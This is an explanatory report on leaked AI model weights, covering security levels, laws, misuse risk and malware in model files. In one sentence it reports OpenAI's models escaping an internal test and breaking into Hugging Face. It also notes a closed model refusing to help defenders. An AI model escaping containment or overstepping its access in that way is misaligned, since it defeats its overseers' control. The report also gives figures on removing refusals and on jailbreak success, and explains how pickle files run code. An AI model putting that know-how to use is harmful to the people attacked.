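| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted disks, staff training, all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
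| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from outside networks, supervised access for everyone |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for preventing leaks, because SL2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. An employee who is allowed to open the weights and wants to publish them may need no hacking skill.

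The levels also depend on the developer controlling every copy. RAND warns that even if the main system is secure, a thief can still get the weights from a less secure copy elsewhere. In a gated release, the developer creates such copies deliberately. Meta could have secured its own servers to SL4 and still lost LLaMA through a recipient.

Experts disagreed sharply about limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Some called this an extremely useful defence, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to normal use. The size of the service may explain part of the disagreement. A token of text takes about 4 bytes, so a server that produces 1,000 tokens a second sends out about 0.35 GB a day. If hardware enforced that limit, removing a 4,800 GB file would take 38 years. A service producing a million tokens a second needs about 346 GB a day, and a thief who could secretly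 use the whole allowance would remove the same file in two weeks. A busy developer therefore has to divide its outgoing traffic into small, separately limited channels or check what is leaving.

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A first detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since set out requirements for AI data centres.

### What levels developers have reached

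Developers have published goals more often than results. AI Lab Watch, a critical newsletter on the industry, says that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do, with the strictest level for models that could carry out AI research almost without humans. But the newsletter says these are only recommendations and that nobody outside the company can check them.

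Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had implemented its ASL-3 security standard, which includes limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The company says the standard protects its weights against most attackers. Shortly before the announcement, however, it narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to systems that handle the weights. These insiders are well placed to leak a model, so a developer can meet the standard and still be vulnerable to a leak.

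The reviews reported in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic around or below SL3, the most specific outside judgement so far. This is broadly consistent with Anthropic's own description, since SL3 includes protection against insiders. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to research ideas. A person can pass these on in a short conversation, so a company that guards its weights well can still lose the knowledge needed to train similar ones.

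Past incidents are also a reason to be cautious about companies' descriptions of their own security. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic intended. Neither incident exposed weights.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should not be "grading their own homework" and propose regular outside audits with access to confidential information. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. The two highest, which would eventually let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible. An outside review that finds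 good security therefore deserves more trust than a company's announcement, but it may have missed something the company did not disclose.

### What tighter access costs others

A researcher who can use a model only through the developer's service can study its answers but usually not its internal calculations. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat earlier experiments. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, looks for secure ways to let outside evaluators study a closed model more deeply without taking a copy of the weights.

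Such arrangements take staff time, and the developer decides who can participate. Research groups that have no contacts at a large company, or that want to publish criticism of it, may be at a disadvantage under a system of individual agreements, even if the agreements formally protect their independence.

A customer such as a hospital or law firm that cannot run the model on its own computers has to send confidential data to someone else or choose another model. Extra checks can also slow the service and raise its price.

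Inside the company, tighter security can make research harder. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless no more than the low tens of people are authorised to access them, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests letting more people use the weights through software that prevents copying. This seems the best compromise, since most staff need to run experiments on a model but don't need the file itself.

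### Security and reporting duties

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of models with "systemic risk" to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. An explanatory passage in the act says this protection should consider "accidental model leakage" and "unauthorised releases", so the duty covers mistakes as well as hacking. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

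Article 55 also requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The act defines these by their consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A leak with no known victim might not qualify. But the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 names the "exfiltration of model weights" as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and gives signatories five days to report one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused.

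The code's security commitment stops applying to a model once its weights are publicly available for download. This makes sense for an open release, and also after a leak, when there is nothing left to protect in that file. But as a result, the code treats a leak mainly as something to prevent and report, and contains little about models already in circulation.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law sets no minimum standard, so each company chooses its own practices but breaks the law if it ignores them. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

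SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition includes theft of a model's weights, but only theft "that results in death or bodily injury". If someone posted a leading closed model on a public torrent, this part of the definition would not require a report until somebody was hurt or killed. Proving that the leak led to the harm might then take months.

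New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act keeps a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

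President Trump tried to limit such state laws with a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order left SB 53 in force, because only an act of Congress or a court ruling can override a state law, and neither had done so by early 2026. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must also disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This rule may make a leak public sooner than the AI laws do, because it depends on the damage to the company and applies even if no one is injured.

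RAND has also considered how governments could enforce stronger security. The options include binding standards for developers of high-risk models, government approval for companies that sell AI to federal agencies, and certification by an industry group. Any of these would give outsiders more to check than SB 53, which a developer can comply with more easily if its framework is vague than if it is detailed.

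### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued a short-lived rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule did not restrict weights that a developer had published openly.

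Most companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries that faced limits on buying chips. The announcement ended the rule in practice, though removing its text from the regulations still required a formal step.

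Under the withdrawn rule, a person who uploaded a controlled model to a public website would presumably have exported it to every country without a licence. Prosecutors could then have brought a charge that did not depend on economic motive, which is the weak point of trade secret law in such cases.

There is no standing licence requirement specifically for weights, but general export law still restricts dealings with embargoed countries, listed companies and certain military users. A developer that sent weights to one of them could break that law. The government can also impose controls on a particular company by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, so it can create a licence requirement for a single model very quickly.

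### When a foreseeable leak is the developer's fault

On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Zuckerberg about LLaMA. They said the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably" and that Meta "should have known" this would happen, given its "seemingly minimal protections" (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered hosting the model for researchers instead of sending them the file.

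The letter has no legal force, but its questions resemble those a court would ask in a negligence case. Someone harmed by a leaked model would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, took too little care and thereby caused the harm. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime, but they make exceptions when the first person controlled the danger and could foresee the crime. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), Britain's highest court accepted that the government could be liable for damage that young offenders did to a yacht after their guards went to bed.

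The number of recipients supports the senators' view that the leak was foreseeable. If each of 4,000 researchers independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking LLaMA, the chance of at least one leak would be 98%. At 0.01% each, it would still be 33%. Meta may not have approved all 4,000 before the torrent appeared, and it had some reason for confidence because its earlier model, OPT-175B, apparently had not leaked. But LLaMA was far easier to run than OPT-175B, as Meta had advertised.

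A developer can foresee a leak and still not be careless in sharing the weights. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose hosting a model for researchers costs $1 million more than sending them the weights, and reduces the chance of a leak from 50% to 5%. Hosting is worth the extra money if a leak would do more than about $2.2 million of harm to other people. A court should also count against hosting any research that only people with the weights could do. The senators accepted that full access allows kinds of testing that closed systems make harder.

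Causation would often be the hardest part of a victim's claim to prove. The senators expected LLaMA to help spammers and fraudsters, but a victim of fraud would have to show that the criminal used the leaked model and would have been less successful with another tool. Few victims could find out which model wrote a message.

Meta also had an awkward but effective answer to the charge of carelessness, which was that it lawfully gave away a better model six weeks after the letter. A court would struggle to explain why losing control of LLaMA in March wronged the public when publishing Llama 2 in July did not. The comparison is less exact because Meta had trained Llama 2's chat versions to refuse harmful requests.

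A developer that keeps a model closed because it considers the model dangerous has no such defence. Its safety reports would show that it foresaw the harm. If it then left the weights on a poorly protected server, or sent them to thousands of people after minimal checks, a negligence claim would be much stronger than any claim over LLaMA. The possibility that safety reports will be used as evidence gives companies a reason to write less about risk, though the reporting laws partly counteract this by requiring them to publish something.

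Europe's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It lets injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. But a manufacturer has a defence if it did not put the product on the market, and a developer could argue that a thief or a disloyal recipient put the model there. The argument is stronger for a model the developer never released than for one it was already selling as a service, but no court has yet considered either situation.

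## Misuse and public safety after a leak

How much a leak endangers the public depends mainly on what the leaked model can do that freely available models cannot. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability, so leaking an older model usually adds little danger, though leaking one well ahead of open-weight models could add a great deal. The developer could not see how people used the leaked model or stop them, and users could remove its trained refusals.

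### What the developer can no longer do

A developer that runs its model as a service can see the requests it receives. It may notice that one customer is asking for a piece of malware in twenty harmless-looking parts, or that hundreds of accounts are working on the same fraud. Anthropic could count the 24,000 accounts in its distillation complaint because their traffic went through its service. The developer cannot see what people do with leaked copies, and has no account to suspend when somebody reports abuse.

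After a leak, the developer also loses the ability to correct a fault or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's models. After an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The review deals with models that developers released on purpose, but the same limit applies to leaked models.

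A leaked closed model may pose a harder problem than an openly released one, because its developer never prepared it for release. A company that plans to publish weights knows that users can switch off any filter supplied with them. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test what happens when people tamper with the model, and give outsiders partial access first. According to Casper and colleagues, leaving out whole areas of science has left some models with much less knowledge of biological weapons, even after tampering, though one such attempt with gpt-oss did not work. It is unclear whether this can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A company that never expects to publish has less reason to take these steps, and may rely instead on filters and monitoring that stay on its servers when the weights leak.

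### How well refusals survive

Once a model's weights leak, somebody can remove its trained refusals. The clearest recent figures on how completely this works come from a break-in at Prime Intellect, a US company that runs open-weight models for customers. For about 53 hours in November 2026, an intruder replaced the company's copy of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash with a publicly available version that somebody had altered to stop it refusing. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* gives test results for the altered weights on three standard sets of prompts.

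| Test | Prompts | Refusals before alteration | Refusals after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

In total, refusals fell from 600 of 653 prompts to 3. The company found no effect on two tests of ability, one using difficult science questions and the other using customer service tasks that require tools. It did not publish those scores, and two tests could miss a loss of other abilities. A model that stops refusing may also answer harmful requests badly, for example by writing malware that does not work. But if a capable model keeps its abilities when it loses its refusals, the refusals offer little protection once its weights have leaked.

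Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion for models in general. They write that people can undo the safeguards in any model with enough further training on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the work burdensome. People can get around some models' safeguards without any further training. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic tried simple ways around the refusals of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, without altering it. In simulated tests, these techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but they failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

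Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in the comparison. Claude's result would also be a poor guide to a leaked copy, which would lack any protection that runs on Anthropic's servers.

WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, which are models altered to remove refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, which also includes models tagged "uncensored" and "heretic".

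Both figures count labels, so an altered model that users have compressed in three ways may appear three times, and an unlabelled one does not appear at all. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, tried to find the unlabelled ones by tracing each upload back to its source models and datasets. One upload had a parent model with no moderation and had been trained on data deliberately stripped of safety material, so the researchers inferred that it was probably uncensored too.

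The counts also don't measure how people use the models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Many people have innocent reasons to dislike refusals, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own company's network. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, answered that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed goes much further.

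Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but not models altered only to stop refusing requests. In early October the site removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking. Other altered models by the same creator stayed up, and Hugging Face did not explain why it treated them differently.

Refusals should be as easy to remove from a leaked model as from an openly released one, because both are the same kind of file. There would probably be fewer altered copies, though, because Hugging Face would receive a takedown notice if someone uploaded an altered version of a leaked GPT or Claude, and few volunteers own the hardware to alter a very large model and check that it still works. However, if someone shared one good altered copy by torrent, others could download it without having to alter the model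 themselves.

### The record after LLaMA

In their June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley predicted that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. According to the letter, ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needs money, but LLaMA wrote it. Meta had trained LLaMA to continue text, not to act as an assistant, so it had hardly any safeguards for a fraudster to remove.

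The letter gave two examples of what had already happened. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating service Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its chatbot Alpaca soon after release because it gave false and troubling answers. Both were far less serious than the harms the senators feared. For malware, phishing and financial fraud, the letter cited only ChatGPT, a closed model.

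Later reports give mixed evidence on whether the leak contributed to misuse. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals could rent from mid-2023, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that was much weaker than LLaMA. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to China's army had built a military intelligence tool on a Llama model with 13 billion weights. By then anyone could download Llama 2, so the leak may have made no difference to the researchers.

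The evidence is stronger for images. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People have been merging image models for years, so it is hard to tell whether any of these tools descend from leaked weights. The pornographic fakes reportedly made with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 are easier to connect to a leak because users were making them before the model's official release.

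Nobody appears to have systematically counted the crimes people committed with LLaMA. Such a count would be hard to make, because there is no central log of how people use private copies and a fraudulent email rarely contains evidence that a model wrote it. The senators asked Meta what it was doing to track misuse on its own platforms. Meta was better placed to look than most developers because fraudsters use Facebook and WhatsApp to reach their victims, but it would have seen only the messages, not the software used to write them.

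Detecting misuse can depend on luck. In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found a network of 1,140 fake Twitter accounts because some of them had posted ChatGPT's standard refusals by mistake. The operators had apparently been posting the model's answers without reading them. If they had used a model that never refused, the researchers would have had no such phrases to search for. Known cases of misuse will therefore tend to involve closed models, whose developers watch for abuse and whose refusals sometimes appear in public.

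A small effect could also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If reported fraud rises or falls by 10% from year to year, a 1% increase due to LLaMA would not be noticeable in the totals. A 50% increase in a few months would have been hard to miss, and people would have looked for a cause. The lack of any such jump is decent evidence that the leak did not cause a disaster, but not that it did no harm. It is also very weak evidence about stronger models, since LLaMA could not break into computers on its own.

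### Marginal risk

The question in most arguments about released weights is what harm would have happened anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to answer it. Applied to a leak, it amounts to a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the leak − expected harm without it

Some harm would usually occur without the leak, because criminals already have search engines, hacking tools, human accomplices, other open models and ways to trick closed ones. An analyst therefore has to name a specific threat, such as personalised phishing emails, and establish how much of it already exists and how well current defences cope, before estimating what the new model adds and how easily people could defend themselves against it. The analyst should also state the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked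 earlier studies of open models against these steps and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several of the most discussed threats, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A model may write an excellent phishing email, for example, but if the bottleneck for criminals is getting past spam filters or moving the stolen money, better emails will not produce many more victims.

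A fair objection to judging each release only against the last one is that small increases add up. If each of ten releases makes attacks 5% more harmful than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, yet attacks end up 63% more harmful. This objection applies less to leaks than to open releases, because leaks are rare and open releases come every few weeks. It is still a reason to track the total increase as well.

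### How far open-weight models lag behind

The most important comparison for a leaked closed model is with the best open-weight model available at the time. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models using 70 narrow tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

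Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reaches a similar estimate using a different method. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on the group's combined cyber score. Estimates for general ability vary more. AISI gives 4 to 8 months, based on outside data, while Casper and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that put the lag at 6 to 12 months. Lambert's upper estimate of 18 months now looks too long for hacking, though he was writing about general ability.

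These figures compare models by release date, which can understate a leaked model's lead. If open models are six months behind and somebody leaks a closed model three months before its planned release, the leaked model would be about nine months ahead of them. Tests on narrow tasks may also understate the gap if open models are weaker at combining many steps into a whole attack. AISI warns that its result does not predict how future open models will compare.

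### When open-weight models are already as good

Miqu is the simplest case. When it leaked, Mistral's own Mixtral was already free to download and performed about as well in most early tests. A spammer who wanted a capable model without an account could have downloaded Mixtral a month earlier, with clear permission to use it. Miqu's marginal risk was therefore close to zero for nearly every threat.

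The LLaMA leak gave fraudsters something new, because the model was better than the open models people could run at home in March 2023. Llama 2 replaced it in July, so most of any extra harm from the leak must have occurred within about four and a half months, unless the leak was also the reason Meta released Llama 2 openly. In that case, the leak would be partly responsible for everything people later did with Llama 2, good and bad.

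If a closed model from early 2025 leaked today, the effects would be similar to those of the Miqu leak. The developer might lose a substantial amount of money while the public faced no noticeable danger.

Comparing a leaked model's overall performance with that of public models can miss a specialised ability. NovelAI's model was no better than Stable Diffusion at most subjects, but it was far better at anime, which affected artists who drew in that style. A leaked model that scored poorly overall could still be dangerous if it had been trained on confidential chemistry or working exploits.

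### When the leaked model is well ahead

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no open model could build sophisticated attacks on its own, so a leak of the preview's weights would have given attackers a new capability. The podcast host Rob Wiblin called the prospect of criminals or hostile states getting it "an actual disaster". Nathan Lambert argued against alarm in Interconnects that same week. In October he concluded that even an accidental open release of Mythos would have been more or less "fine", with a clear increase in incidents but no sudden jump in danger. By then GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the preview in this respect and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little sign that much had changed.

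A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but admits he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. Lambert also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that defenders are fixing flaws.

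The comparison with GLM-5.3 probably makes an April leak look safer than it would have been. GLM-5.3 came out about five months after Anthropic's announcement. In that time, the company's partners were using Mythos to look for flaws, and at least some of the most important software was repaired. If the weights had leaked on the first day, attackers would have had the model five months earlier, when that software was still unrepaired. Open models catching up later would not have reversed any theft or damage in that time. Lambert is right that no collapse followed GLM-5.3, but that is because defenders had Mythos before attackers had a comparable model.

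How much a better model adds also depends on the target. Stokel-Walker reports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3, an open model, produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 20 attempts would succeed at least once 92% of the time, and a stronger model would mainly save the attacker some computing. But the 12% may be an average over some flaws that the model can nearly always exploit and others that it never can. A leaked model would matter most for the second group, because retrying with GLM-5.3 would not help. The cost of running a very large model would stop some attackers, but not well-funded ones.

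Estimates of how far open models trail proprietary ones are less useful for biological weapons, because they measure hacking or general ability. Anthropic adopted its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its newest model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. If open models are a year behind or less, some may already have reached that point. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill to grow and spread a pathogen, and better instructions may not make up for a lack of these.

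However, a successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, and a new vaccine takes months at best, while a software company can send out a fix within days. The same six-month lead over open models could therefore be tolerable for hacking but unacceptable for biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that attackers have a built-in advantage in both fields. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), Amodei opposes banning open-weight models but wants the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. A leak could make a model public before anyone had finished those tests.

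### What states and criminals gain from publication

A secret theft gives the model to one government or gang, usually one already good at breaking into well-defended networks, while publication makes it available to all the others too. A small state with a modest cyber force, or a ransomware group, could not have stolen a leading model's weights from a data centre, but it can download them as a torrent.

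Criminals would also get help from hobbyists, though few hobbyists intend this. After a public leak, hobbyists do much of the work of compressing the model, removing its refusals and writing software around it. They do this for free and post the results, as they did with LLaMA and Miqu. A spy agency that keeps a stolen model secret has to do all of this with its own staff.

Publication also makes attacks harder to trace. If investigators found signs of a closed model in an attack, that would be a useful clue if only one foreign government was thought to hold a stolen copy, but it would mean very little if thousands of copies were in circulation. A government that had secretly stolen the model earlier could therefore use it more freely after someone else leaked it.

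A public leak has one advantage for defenders, because everybody knows about it. The developer can use the model itself to look for flaws before attackers find them, and warn software makers which kinds of attack to expect. After a secret theft, nobody does this, perhaps for months. A theft by a highly capable state could therefore do more damage to a few important targets, such as a rival's military networks, while a public leak would lead to smaller attacks on many more victims. Hospitals and local councils, which are slow to install updates, would probably be harmed more by the leak.

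### Benefits to defenders and researchers

Supporters of open weights argue that defenders need strong models as much as attackers do. One example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. Perrigo reports that, according to Hugging Face, the company could detect the intrusion only with a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to help. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic often refuse questions about hacking and cannot always distinguish a victim from an attacker.

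Days later Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. Nvidia argued that defenders who cannot "inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own infrastructure" are at a disadvantage when they must act fast. Nvidia sells the chips for that infrastructure, and Hugging Face has long campaigned for open models, but a safeguard did hinder a defender in this incident. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise GLM-5.3's weak safeguards, accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems.

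Safety researchers have also benefited. Casper and colleagues mention that the open release of DeepSeek's R1 gave outsiders a model close to the best of its time, which they could study in more depth than through a company's service. Researchers with the weights can also test ways of making refusals harder to remove.

A leak helps attackers about as much as an open release of the same model would, but it helps defenders much less, at least until the developer permits its use or a lawful model catches up. A hospital's security team can install an open-weight model right away, but the hospital's lawyers would probably reject a leaked one, as would most universities and their funders. Criminals can use either without such approval. Independent researchers willing to take the legal risk could still learn from the leaked weights, but they might find it hard to publish their findings, and other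 laboratories would hesitate to check them.

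## Risks for people who download or build on leaked weights

People who download leaked weights may get malware, an altered model or a fake. Files in some model formats can run code when opened, and criminals have used supposed leaks as bait. A careful hobbyist can avoid most of these dangers, but a firm that builds a product on a leaked model also takes on commercial problems that technical precautions can't solve.

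### How a model file can carry code

To use a saved model, a program must first load it, turning the file back into a working model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the file formats into two groups. Data-based formats, such as Safetensors and GGUF, hold the weights and some descriptive information for the program to read. Code-based formats contain instructions that the program runs to rebuild the model. The best known is pickle, the Python programming language's built-in way of saving objects.

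A pickle file is a list of commands that Python follows in order. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that one command can fetch a function by name and another can run it with inputs from the file. These commands normally rebuild arrays of weights, but a malicious file can use them to call the function that passes commands to the operating system, and so copy passwords or download a program before the user types a prompt. The model may still work normally afterwards.

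Hugging Face released Safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle, and the format has since been through independent security audits. Pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues found it in about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first includes older repositories, but new projects seem to be moving away from pickle.

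Older leaks remain in their original file formats. The LLaMA files used a format based on pickle, while Miqu was in GGUF. There appears to be no public report of malware in the original files of either leak.

Recent versions of PyTorch, a widely used program for training and running models, refuse by default to run pickle commands outside a short approved list. This blocks the usual attacks but also some harmless models. Of 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues checked, 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch would not load with this restriction on. Some software turns the restriction off to avoid such failures.

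### Malicious files on model hosts

Several groups have searched Hugging Face for dangerous files, but they define "dangerous" differently. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* treats any code that could run as unsafe, whatever its purpose. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts only models that contain a working attack. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) and *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describe tools that run each model and record what it does to the computer.

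| Search | Models examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, up to April 1, 2025 | 4.47 million versions | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious code |
| JFrog, 2025 | Not stated | 495 malicious models |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974, from repositories last updated in 2025 | 23 suspicious models |
| Ali and Case, uploads from March 25 to May 5, 2026 | 105,000 | 41 malicious models |
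| Ali and Case, continued to August 19, 2026 | 224,164 | 105 more |

The last three rows give a rate of roughly one bad model in 2,100 to 3,400. Many of these may be tests rather than attacks, since Ali and Case describe only two of their first 41 as real-world malware, and CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a researcher who thought two malicious models looked more like a proof of concept. These rates cover uploads of every kind. The rate could be higher among leaked models, because people looking for one expect an anonymous source and have no official page to compare it with.

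One of the two real attacks was a file disguised as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. The weights for that version should have taken up about 300 MB, but the file was only 10.2 KB. Loading it gave an attacker remote control of the computer. It had 108 downloads in the three days before Ali and Case found it.

Hugging Face shows the results of security scans beside each file, and VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would appear there too. Someone who downloads a model by torrent sees no such warning. Scanners also miss malicious models and flag harmless ones. Four existing scanners caught between 29% and 93% of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models. In a sample of 10,000 models, they flagged 565, of which only 8 proved malicious. Ali and Case's own tool caught 5 of the 8.

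Attackers can also put malware in a script that accompanies the weights, without changing the weights themselves. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a page that copied OpenAI's description of a real model, Privacy Filter, and told users to run a loading script. A function in the script, whose name suggested a security check, fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

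The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers that number almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the page, 657 had names that looked computer-generated. HiddenLayer also found six earlier uploads with nearly the same script. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, but a safe weights format doesn't protect someone who runs the accompanying script.

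### Fake leaks as bait

Criminals can profit from a leak without having the leaked files. TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that GitHub pages were offering "leaked" copies of Claude Code that contained malware within 24 hours of the accidental release of its source code on March 31, 2026. One page promised unlocked business features and no message limits. The security company Zscaler found that page near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code".

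The download contained a Windows program that installed two others. Vidar steals saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. GhostSocks sends other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer, so their activity appears to come from the victim. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* describes a third program, PureLog Stealer, which also steals passwords and wallets.

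Trend Micro counted 533 downloads of the latest archive by April 7. The attackers had already replaced two earlier archives, whose counts are lost, so total downloads were higher. The number of infected computers is unknown, since some people never open the file and others are security researchers. TrendAI found 104 GitHub projects with related names from the week after the leak, and confirmed that two of them spread malware.

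The same group had probably been active since February, using the names of more than 25 products. One page offered a download of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. The group's archives were between 78 and 167 MB. Even at 4 bits per weight, 167 MB can hold only about 334 million weights, a twentieth of the number in the smallest LLaMA model, so a "leaked" leading model of that size is certainly fake. A large file size doesn't show that a download is genuine or safe, because an attacker can package an infected program with a genuine open-weight model.

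### Altered weights and hidden triggers

Even if a file contains no malware, its weights may differ from the ones the developer trained. Somebody may have compressed them, merged them with others or trained them further. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held the altered models themselves and 8,164 held compressed copies. Most people who download such a model therefore get a copy at least two steps removed from the developer's file. The uploaders usually say what they changed, but an anonymous person who posts a leaked model may not.

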